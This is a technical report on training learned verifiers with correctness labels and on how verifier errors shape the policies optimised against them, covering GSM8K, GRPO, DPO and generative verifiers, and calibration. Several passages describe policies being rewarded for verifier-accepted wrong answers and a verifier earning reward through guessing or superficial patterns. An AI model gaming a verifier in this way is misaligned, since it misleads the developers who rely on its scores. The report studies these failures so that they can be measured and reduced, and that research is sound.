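# Training learned verifiers on correctness labels, and how their errors affect the policies optimised against them

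## Verifiers, correctness labels and policies

A learned verifier is a model that predicts whether a language model's response to a problem is correct. Developers train it on responses labelled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, then use its predictions when no one is available to check the responses. They can use these predictions to pick the best of several responses or as the reward when training a language model. Verifiers make mistakes, and optimising a language model against a verifier's score also optimises it against those mistakes.

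Much of the present practice goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Language models at the time could write out solutions to school arithmetic problems, but they often made a mistake in one step and could not recover from it. Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 such problems with worked answers, a dataset known as GSM8K, and trained models to solve the problems and to judge attempted solutions.

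### One problem through the loop

In one of their problems, paraphrased here, Jeff and Brad split $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the task is to find Jeff's share. The answer is $80.

A language model writes text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. It may therefore give different responses to the same problem. A *response* is one complete output, including the reasoning and the final answer. The model's *policy* is the probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all possible responses $y$ to a problem $x$. The *base policy*, $\pi_0$, is the model's policy before optimisation against a verifier.

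Cobbe and colleagues print several responses to this problem. One sets five times Brad's share equal to 100, finds that Brad has 20 and answers 80. Another starts from the same equation, wrongly solves it as 25 and answers 100. A third gives Brad the whole 100 dollars and Jeff 400. We can treat these as three samples from one base policy and add an invented fourth, which multiplies 4 by 5 without justification, subtracts the result from 100 and also answers 80.

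A short program then assigns the *correctness labels* by comparing each final answer with the answer key. The four responses get 1, 0, 0 and 1. The invented response gets a 1 despite its faulty reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the labelling method. They drew 100 responses for each of about 7,500 training problems, which gave them about 750,000 examples, each with a problem, a response and a label.

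The verifier is a second language model that reads a problem and a response and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the response is correct. Training moves that number towards the labels. This verifier never receives the answer key, 80, as an input, so it can also score responses to problems that have no answer key.

In the last step, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 responses from the policy for each test problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The verifiers still made mistakes. On the problem about Jeff and Brad, the larger verifier's top-ranked solution gave 80 as the answer, while the smaller verifier's gave 400.

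Calling the second choice an error requires an *oracle*, a judgement we trust more than the verifier's. For a sum, the answer key is enough if "correct" means only "has the right final answer". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that this definition is itself a choice. If the designer wants valid reasoning, the key wrongly accepts the invented fourth response. Outside arithmetic, an oracle is often impractical to run during training, or unavailable. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, therefore restricted their experiments to decimal sums, which are easy to check exactly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used the language model GPT-4o as their reference judge for mathematical answers, after confirming on 1,000 examples that it agreed closely with people.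 Mistakes by such a substitute can distort the measured error rates.

### Rules, preference models and process verifiers

A verifier is any rule or model that scores a response for correctness. Most verifiers used for mathematics are rules that extract the final answer, standardise its format and test whether it equals the reference answer. Huang and colleagues examined three popular rule packages and found that more than 99% of the answers the packages accepted were right, but that on average the packages accepted only 86% of correct responses. For example, a rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". On general science questions, the packages accepted less than 60% of correct responses.

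A learned verifier can learn to handle such variation from examples. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them and a learned verifier accepted 78.7%. The rule-based checker failed most often on lists and strings of text. The comparison somewhat favours the learned verifier, because a sample of only correct-judged answers cannot show how many wrong ones it would accept. This verifier compares a response with a reference answer, whereas the one for Jeff and Brad uses only the problem and the response. Both kinds count as learned verifiers in this report if they were trained on correctness labels.

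Preference-based reward models look similar from the outside, since they too are language models that put out a score. Their training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual model of such data sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 at

$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Only the difference matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains: add the same constant to every score and the predictions stay as they were. Such a score can rank two responses without settling whether either is correct. A learned verifier, which the textbook discusses under the name "outcome reward model", learns from each response separately, and its score has a meaning of its own.

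Process verifiers score the individual steps of a solution. Training them requires a label for every step, commonly correct, neutral or incorrect, and people have to supply these labels or find a way to estimate them. But a good process verifier could give a low score to the stray "4 times 5" in the invented response, which a label based on the final answer rewards.

There is little reason to train a verifier for use during training when the answer key is reliable and the answers are short numbers, because a rule takes less compute and, by Huang and colleagues' figures, seldom accepts a wrong answer. There is more reason to train one when the key is missing, as it is for any question a user asks after the model's release, or when answers are hard to compare with the key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with both rule-based and model-based rewards and found that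 a strong model-based verifier mattered most on the data that was hardest to check.

Proofs are an even harder case because the argument itself is the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a proof verifier and used it to reward a model that writes proofs. Labelling then becomes the most laborious part. *ProofVerifier* (2026) obtained labels by combining the verdicts of several language models with human audits, which cut the annotation work by a factor of more than 12.

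### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is *best-of-N*, which samples N responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters do not change, but the procedure as a whole is a new policy because it gives each response a different probability than the base policy does. Cobbe and colleagues use best-of-N with N = 100 at test time, and larger values help only up to a point.

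Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model samples responses, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters using those scores as rewards. The cycle then repeats with samples from the updated policy. When the reward comes from checking correctness, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

The update uses the *policy gradient*. For any sampled response, one can compute the direction to shift the parameters to make that response more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the response was better than some baseline, and in the opposite direction if it was worse. The larger the difference, called the response's *advantage*, the larger the step.

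Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the most common choice for this kind of training, which takes the baseline from other responses to the same problem. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses, the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

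Every token in the response receives this same advantage. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model whose training data was based on rule-based judgements of correctness.

Suppose a verifier gives the four responses about Jeff and Brad scores of 0.9 (the sound 80), 0.7 (the lucky 80), 0.6 (the answer 100) and 0.1 (the answer 400). The mean is 0.575 and the standard deviation about 0.295, so the advantages are roughly 1.10, 0.42, 0.08 and −1.61. The answer 100 is wrong, but the update makes it slightly more probable because its score is slightly above the group's average. If the reward is instead 1 for any score of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three accepted responses then each have an advantage of about 0.58, so the wrong one is reinforced as strongly as the sound one. When all responses in a group have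 the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal.

Many training runs also charge the policy for moving away from where it began. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which averages, over the new policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the base policy seldom gave. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, with the coefficient $\beta$ setting the price of departure. DeepSeekMath used 0.04.

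*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the optimal policy under this objective for rewards of 0 or 1. Its probability for each response is the base policy's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. All accepted responses therefore gain by the same factor relative to rejected ones. With $\beta$ at 0.04 that factor is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, though GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the effective $\beta$. The accepted responses keep their probabilities relative to each other, so if the base policy gave the sound 80 twice as often as a wrong answer that the verifier also accepts, the optimal policy does too. The penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy but does not separate correct responses from accepted errors. A real model may not reach this optimum, and many recent training runs for reasoning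 omit the penalty on the grounds that it is too conservative when solutions are long.

### Counting a verifier's errors

A verifier that gives verdicts can accept an incorrect response or reject a correct one, and a table of counts shows these errors separately. Suppose the base policy produces 1,000 responses, and the oracle judges 400 of them correct.

| | Oracle: correct | Oracle: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
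| **Verifier accepts** | 360 | 30 (false positives) |
| **Verifier rejects** | 40 (false negatives) | 570 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, here 30 out of 600, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of correct responses that it rejects, here 40 out of 400, or 10%. Huang and colleagues found that rules accept 86% of correct responses, which is a false negative rate of 14%. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives Youden's index, $J$, which is 0.85 in this example. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often has a $J$ of 0. If a verifier outputs a probability, all these figures depend on the threshold for acceptance.

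The chance that an accepted response is wrong depends on the proportion of responses that are correct, as well as on the two rates. In the table, that chance is 30 out of 390, about 8%. If the same verifier, with the same rates, is used on harder problems where only 40 responses in 1,000 are correct, it accepts 36 correct responses and 48 incorrect ones. More than half of the responses it accepts are then wrong, although it still judges about 95% of all responses correctly.

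During training, the same gap appears between two averages. Egashira and colleagues use *verifier reward* for the average score that the imperfect verifier gives a policy's responses, and *oracle reward* for the average that a perfect verifier would give them. Training raises the verifier reward. When verdicts are 0 or 1, this reward is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) note in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that such an objective does not distinguish a correct response from an incorrect one that the verifier accepts.

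A verifier can still produce a bad policy even if it is right about most of the base policy's responses, like the one in the table, which is right on 930 of 1,000. Egashira and colleagues saw the oracle reward collapse in training runs where the false positive rate had started very low.

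## How a verifier is trained on correct-or-incorrect labels

Mistakes in the labels can become mistakes in the verifier, so the labelling method matters before any choice of model or loss.

### Where labels come from

When a problem has a short answer, a program can compare the response's final answer with the reference answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses an exact text match for some datasets and, for mathematics, a package that recognises equivalent expressions. For many other questions, it uses a small language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the response's answer, and outputs yes or no. This model does not read the response's reasoning, because reading it might bias its judgement.

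Computer programs are usually checked with unit tests, each pairing an input with the output the program should produce. A program gets a 1 if it passes them all. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a correct program must pass, but a program that passes may still be faulty on inputs that no test covers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which giving the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests lowered measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. Longer test suites can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, MBPP, some programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong.

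Training a verifier for proofs requires human marks, at least at first. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, mathematical experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. People agree on such overall marks more readily than on where an argument fails. In a pilot study reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked solutions to physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error.

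A single mark per response is thus relatively easy to obtain and reliable, but it carries very little information, so researchers call such labels *sparse*. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model whose responses, after ordinary training to solve mathematics problems, averaged about 4,500 *tokens*, the pieces in which a language model reads and writes text. A correctness label for one of these responses is one bit. All 750,000 labels that Cobbe and colleagues collected would fit into less than 100 kilobytes. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, argue that such sparse labels make training inefficient, because a 0 does not record which step failed or why.

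### How labels go wrong

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, as in the invented response about Jeff and Brad. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives a real example. In the problem, Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The response correctly finds that 120 pages remain. It then computes the last hour's reading as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, drops the minus sign without comment, and divides 120 by 30 to get the right answer, 4 hours.

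Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common even among strong models. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three models that were at the frontier in 2026. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. That count is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined by hand solutions in which a 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer, and sorted the flaws they found into six types. In the largest group, with 34 cases, the model applied an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. In 22 cases, faulty working gave the right number by coincidence, as when someone cancels the 6s in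 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the right result appears after a confused derivation that doesn't support it.

Mang and colleagues suspect that many of the miracle steps come from memorised answers. They made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. If a model has memorised the answer to a training problem, the correctness label on its response partly measures recall.

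Mang and colleagues also tested larger models on 32 questions where every right answer from the small model had rested on bad reasoning. The flaw appeared in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because they chose the questions for this flaw.

Labels can also be wrong because a checker rejects a correct answer. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 responses that a popular rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models rejudged these responses and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. A hand check of 200 of those found only one that was wrong. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. The next was formatting, such as a missing space, followed by notation,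 such as an interval in the response where the key has an inequality.

The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses, although *TinyV*'s abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, must be much lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so if the checker accepted nearly all the rest and was right to do so, the rate is about 10%. This is close to the 14% that Huang and colleagues measured for similar checkers.

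The answer key is sometimes wrong. Cobbe and colleagues had workers re-solve a sample of GSM8K problems and estimated that about 1.7% contain serious errors or ambiguities. Answer keys for harder material tend to have more errors. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of human ratings of individual solution steps.

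How label errors affect a verifier probably depends on whether they follow a pattern. A wrong answer key can spoil all 100 labels for a problem in Cobbe and colleagues' data, but it doesn't affect the labels for other problems. Rejections for format recur across problems, so a verifier can learn to give low scores to correct answers written in words. Similarly, if solutions with unsupported jumps often reach right answers, a verifier can learn to accept such jumps.

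A verifier need not reproduce every error in its labels. Cobbe and colleagues show a response that reaches the right answer through a faulty explanation, and their 175-billion-parameter verifier gave it a low score. That score is a mistake according to the final-answer label, but it would be correct under a stricter standard that also judged the explanation. They picked the example by hand, so it shows only that this can happen.

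### The pipeline of Cobbe and colleagues

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model from the GPT-3 family on the human-written solutions in GSM8K to produce a *generator*, the model that supplies the responses. They stopped after two *epochs*, or passes through the training set, because a verifier needs varied responses, both to learn from and to choose among later. More training kept improving the generator's accuracy with a single guess, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, because the model became overconfident and its responses too similar.

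They then sampled 100 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

Cobbe and colleagues started the verifier as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. They suggest that a model can score the generator's responses better if it already represents how the generator writes. They trained the verifier for one epoch on the labelled responses.

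To get a score out of a language model, they changed it very little. After each token, a language model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the verifier's predictions. If $z_t$ is the logit of this special token after the first $t$ tokens of the response, the verifier's score at that point is

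$$v_t = g\,z_t + b,$$

where the gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are the only new parameters. All the other logits remain available for predicting text.

The training objective has two parts. With $c$ for the correctness label, it is

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_t\,(v_t - c)^2}_{\text{on labelled responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_t\left[-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]}_{\text{on human-written solutions}}.$$

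The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the score after each token and the response's label, which is the same for every token. A response of 150 tokens therefore yields 150 predictions but only one bit of information about correctness. Replacing squared loss with cross-entropy made a negligible difference. The second part is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Neither part includes the tokens of the problem. Cobbe and colleagues used equal amounts of sampled responses and human solutions. They had 100 sampled responses for each human solution, so they repeated each human solution 100 times.

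They then varied the main design choices one at a time and measured the share of test problems for which the verifier's top choice had the right answer.

**Scoring every token or only the whole response.** A verifier can predict correctness after every token or only once, after the last token. The single prediction is easier, since the first few tokens of a response rarely show whether the final answer will be correct, and the single-prediction verifier improved faster at first. But it soon began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. The verifier that scored every token overtook it and was still improving late in training. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the extra predictions encourage the model to judge the reasoning throughout the response, whereas a model that makes only one prediction can rely on memorising final answers.

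Verifiers trained on both the language-modelling objective and the correctness labels did better than those trained on the labels alone. This may be because the labels are sparse, while language modelling provides a training signal at every token of the human solutions. A model that predicts good solutions well also has features that are useful for recognising them.

**Dropout** switches off a random portion of the network's internal signals at each training step, 20% in these experiments, so that the model cannot depend too heavily on any of them. It greatly improved the single-prediction verifier, bringing it to about the level of the every-token verifier, and it helped the latter slightly. Scoring every token may therefore help mainly by reducing overfitting, which developers can also do with dropout.

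A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took the success of small verifiers as a sign that they may rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly. But part of the difference arises because a larger generator produces more correct responses, which gives a weak verifier more chances to pick one. The experiment does not separate this effect from the verifier's accuracy.

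### Classifiers and written explanations

Many later verifiers keep this general design but use *cross-entropy* as the loss. They pass the logit through the function $\sigma$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and minimise

$$-\left[c \log v + (1-c)\log(1-v)\right], \qquad v = \sigma(z).$$

For a correct response, the loss is about 0.1 if the verifier gives it a score of 0.9 and 4.6 if the score is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Developers often balance the training data so that half the responses are correct.

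Gao and colleagues tested such a classifier on 256 responses per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier, solved 84.1% of the GSM8K problems and 34.6% of a set of 500 harder problems from the MATH dataset. Choosing the response with the highest classifier score gave a modest improvement, to 86.2% and 35.9%. Using the classifier as a reward for reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model's own answers from 77.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 31.3% on the MATH problems.

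Gao and colleagues' method, Math-Minos, adds information that the labels lack. Before training on labels, the verifier learns from 30,000 examples to write explanations of which steps are right or wrong. GPT-4 wrote these examples, but its own verdicts on individual steps were right 85% of the time on GSM8K and only 60% on MATH, so the researchers gave it the correct label for each step and asked only for the explanation. They then trained the verifier as an ordinary classifier, which means that in use it produces a score in one pass without writing an explanation.

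This raised the accuracy of the chosen responses to 87.3% on GSM8K and 37.4% on MATH. When the improved verifier supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the trained policy reached 83.6% and 32.8%, between one and two points more than with the plain classifier. The result supports the complaint that binary labels carry too little information. But Math-Minos learns from step labels as well as whole-response labels, so its gains do not show how much more a verifier could learn from whole-response labels alone.

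### Training on correct-incorrect pairs

Correctness labels can also produce the kind of pairs that preference-based reward models are trained on. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) pairs every correct response to a problem with every incorrect one and treats the correct response as preferred. The four responses about Jeff and Brad, with labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, would give four pairs. A problem whose responses are all correct or all incorrect gives none.

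They train on these pairs by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The verifier $V$ is a language model that starts as a copy of a fixed reference model $V_0$. For a correct response $y^+$ and an incorrect response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{V(y^+ \mid x)}{V_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{V(y^- \mid x)}{V_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Each fraction measures how much more probable the response has become since training began, and the loss falls when the correct response gains more than the incorrect one. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how close the verifier stays to the reference model. Hosseini and colleagues rank new responses by $V(y \mid x)$, the probability that the trained model gives to the response itself, so the verifier needs no separate output.

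*V-STaR* also gathers its data in rounds. In each of three rounds, the current generator produces 16 responses per problem. The correct ones go into the generator's training data, and all 16 go into the verifier's. As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, which makes them more useful for training the verifier. When the verifier chose the best of 64 responses, the full method beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming.

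Those gains reflect both the pairs and better data, so Hosseini et al. compared a DPO verifier with a classifier in the style of Cobbe et al. on identical data. On GSM8K, only the DPO verifier could make good use of more than four candidates. They trained both with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that leave the rest of the model unchanged, and this may have handicapped the classifier. The original verifier of Cobbe et al. had continued to benefit from more candidates up to 400.

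The later paper *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite ranking from *V-STaR*. DPO verifiers did worse than a simple yes-or-no verifier, which was about as good as an ordinary classifier or slightly better. The advantage of pairs over separate labels thus seems to depend on the training setup.

The probability a language model assigns to a response, like a preference-based reward model's score, can be used to rank responses, but it does not show whether any of them is correct. It also depends on length, because it is a product over the response's tokens and so tends to be low for long responses, whether they are right or wrong. A developer therefore could not simply accept every response above some threshold.

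### Verifiers that write before they judge

Zhang and colleagues observe that a classifier does not use a language model's ability to generate text. In the simplest form of their method, the verifier's input is the problem, the response and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and it is trained to output the word that matches the label. Its score is the probability of "Yes". This is still cross-entropy training on the same labels, which probably explains why the results are so close to a classifier's.

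The larger change is that the verifier writes out a check of the solution, called a *rationale*, before answering yes or no. In one example, a problem includes a bundle of two services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off. The response overlooks the word "each" and charges only $8 for the bundle. A classifier gave this response a score of 0.999, while the verifier with rationales worked out that the bundle costs $16 and gave the response 0.0015.

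Zhang and colleagues used the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the rationales in the training data, and kept only those whose final verdict matched the correctness label. This filter is weak because a worthless rationale still ends in the right verdict half the time by chance. They got better rationales by also giving Gemini a reference solution to compare with. The verifier does not receive this solution in training or in use.

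Rationales can contain mistakes too, so the verifier writes several and averages the results. With $K$ rationales $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, e_i),$$

and most of the reported results use $K = 32$. Zhang and colleagues also train the verifier to solve problems, by adding a language-modelling loss on correct solutions. This helped on all their tasks, as the second part of the objective had helped Cobbe and colleagues, although too much of it made verification worse.

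On GSM8K, using this verifier to choose among Gemini's responses raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Harder problems give a more informative comparison with a classifier. For these, Zhang and colleagues used verifiers trained only on school arithmetic. On college mathematics, Gemini alone solved 47.6% of problems. Choosing among 32 responses raised this to 53.0% with a classifier and 56.1% with the verifier that writes rationales. On MATH, the verifier with rationales needed 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions to match the classifier's result with 32. However, writing 32 rationales for each candidate takes far more computation than one pass of a classifier, so the verifier may well use more computation in total.

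### Training a verifier to judge by reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, developers don't need to collect rationales. The verifier writes its own rationale, ends with a verdict, and gets a reward if the verdict matches the label. In effect, judging a response becomes another problem with a short answer, so developers can train the verifier with the same algorithms they use to train models to solve problems.

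Chen and colleagues trained three models to judge their own responses. At each step, the model solves a batch of problems and a rule-based checker labels the results. The procedure discards malformed responses and any problem for which every response was wrong. It then picks examples from many problems, half correct and half incorrect. Without this balance, a model could earn most of the reward early in training by calling every response wrong. Finally, the model judges the selected responses, and GRPO updates it according to the rewards.

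Chen and colleagues tested the resulting verifiers by having them judge another model's solutions. They also tested models trained only to solve problems.

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The smallest model started below the 50% expected from random guessing and improved the most. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning to solve problems does little for verification holds for the two smaller models, but the largest model's verification improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to verify.

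Training to verify also affected problem solving. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of problems after training only to verify and 38.9% after training only to solve. Its responses were about a quarter as long after training only to verify as after training only to solve. When training alternated between the two, the model solved 40.3%.

Rewarding only the verdict works poorly when one needs a score. Suppose a response has probability $q$ of being correct, given everything the verifier can extract from it. The verdict "correct" earns $q$ on average, and "incorrect" earns $1-q$. The verifier maximises its reward by always giving the likelier verdict, whether $q$ is 0.55 or 0.99, so once it is fully optimised, its verdicts cannot rank two responses that are both more likely correct than not.

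Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, therefore ask the verifier for a rating $s$ from 0 to 10. They convert it to a probability $\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08s$ and set the reward to

$$c \log \hat p + (1-c)\log(1-\hat p).$$

The average reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals $q$, so a response with $q = 0.55$ should get a rating of about 5.6. They chose this reward over squared error, which they say often pushes ratings to the extremes. Their formula keeps $\hat p$ between 0.1 and 0.9 to keep training stable, which also means that every response with $q$ above 0.9 should get the same rating of 10.

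Their verifier has 8 billion parameters and rates two responses at a time. With responses from a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 77% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, using three quarters as many tokens as majority voting. They also gave its written comments to three models, which then produced final answers. One model improved from 65% to 71% on the same contest, and the others improved by one or two points. The contest has only 30 problems, so the largest of these gains is about two problems.

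Rewarding a verifier for its verdict does not ensure that its rationale is sound. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a verifier for images, warns that a model can earn a high reward by guessing or following superficial patterns. It therefore has the verifier mark errors with boxes in the image, which a rule can check, instead of only describing them in words. An error in a mathematical argument has no equally simple check unless someone has labelled the steps.

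### What recent systems use

According to Chen and colleagues, developers of verifiers that generate text first trained them to imitate examples, then moved to DPO and, more recently, to reinforcement learning. The 2025 and 2026 systems mostly fit this account. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trains a judge that reads a problem and a solution and outputs 1 or 0, with a reward of 1 whenever the output matches a hidden label from a rule-based checker. *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses reinforcement learning with the experts' marks to train a verifier that lists the problems it finds in a proof before giving a score.

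Classifiers remain in use where computation is scarce. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) adds a small scoring head and trains it with cross-entropy on 16 responses to each of about 7,300 MATH questions, for a total of roughly 117,000 labels. The scores then weight the votes in a majority vote. This is close to what Cobbe and colleagues did five years earlier, but with a different loss and fewer responses.

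*TinyV* is an intermediate case. Xu and colleagues tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a problem, the reference answer and a response's answer, then output "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 examples, half labelled "True" and half "False" by the larger language models in their audit. A version that wrote an analysis first was too slow for reinforcement learning, where the verifier has to score every response at every step. The version that skipped the analysis added an overhead of only 6% to training, partly because it runs only when the rule-based checker has rejected a response.

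With this addition, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 68.7% on a set of problems with hard-to-check answers, compared with 58.6% when trained with the rule-based checker alone. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, although its score on one of them fell by about a point. The addition can turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse, so any new errors are false positives.

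## What squared loss makes a verifier estimate

Correctness labels are 0 or 1, but a trained verifier gives most responses a score in between. If training minimises squared loss, the ideal score is the probability that the response is correct, given the verifier's input.

### The probability of correctness

Take a group of responses that look the same to the verifier, so that it has to give them all one score, $v$. Let $q$ be the share of them that are correct. The expected squared loss on this group is

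$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The score affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when $v = q$. If 70 of 100 such responses are correct, a score of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while 0.5 gives 0.25 and 1 gives 0.30. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for any labels, squared loss is lowest when the score equals the average label given the verifier's input.

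*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a predictor with limited information or computing power can be uncertain whether a finished response is correct, even though the response either is or isn't. The probability $q$ therefore depends on the verifier, because a strong one can tell apart responses that look alike to a weak one. It also depends on the policy that wrote the responses. If a weak verifier recognises only a certain style of solution, its best score for that style is the share of such solutions that are correct in its training data, but another policy's solutions in that style may be correct more or less often.

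### Three sources of loss

A verifier can fall short of this ideal by attaching the wrong number to a group of responses, or by giving one score to responses with different chances of being correct. Let $m$ be the share of correct responses among all those that receive the same score $v$. Averaged over all responses, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(v-c)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(v-m)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(m-q)^2]}_{\text{failure to separate}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

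A verifier is *calibrated* if the first term is zero, so that, for example, 70% of the responses it scores 0.7 are correct.

Suppose four equally common kinds of response have chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of being correct. The verifier gives 0.9 to the first two kinds and 0.1 to the others. Of the responses scored 0.9, 80% are correct, and of those scored 0.1, 20% are, so miscalibration adds 0.01 to the loss. Each kind's chance is also 0.1 away from the average for its score, which adds another 0.01. The irreducible part is 0.15, for a total of 0.17. Changing the two scores to 0.8 and 0.2 would remove the miscalibration without changing how the verifier ranks any two responses. Remapping scores in this way cannot recover the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, because the verifier gave both kinds the same score.

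The irreducible part of the loss depends on how fully the verifier's input determines the label. If the verifier reads the whole response and a fixed answer key determines the label, then in principle every $q$ is 0 or 1, the irreducible term is zero, and a stronger verifier could remove all of the remaining loss. The term matters when the input omits information that affects the label, as with an unfinished response, or when the labels are partly random.

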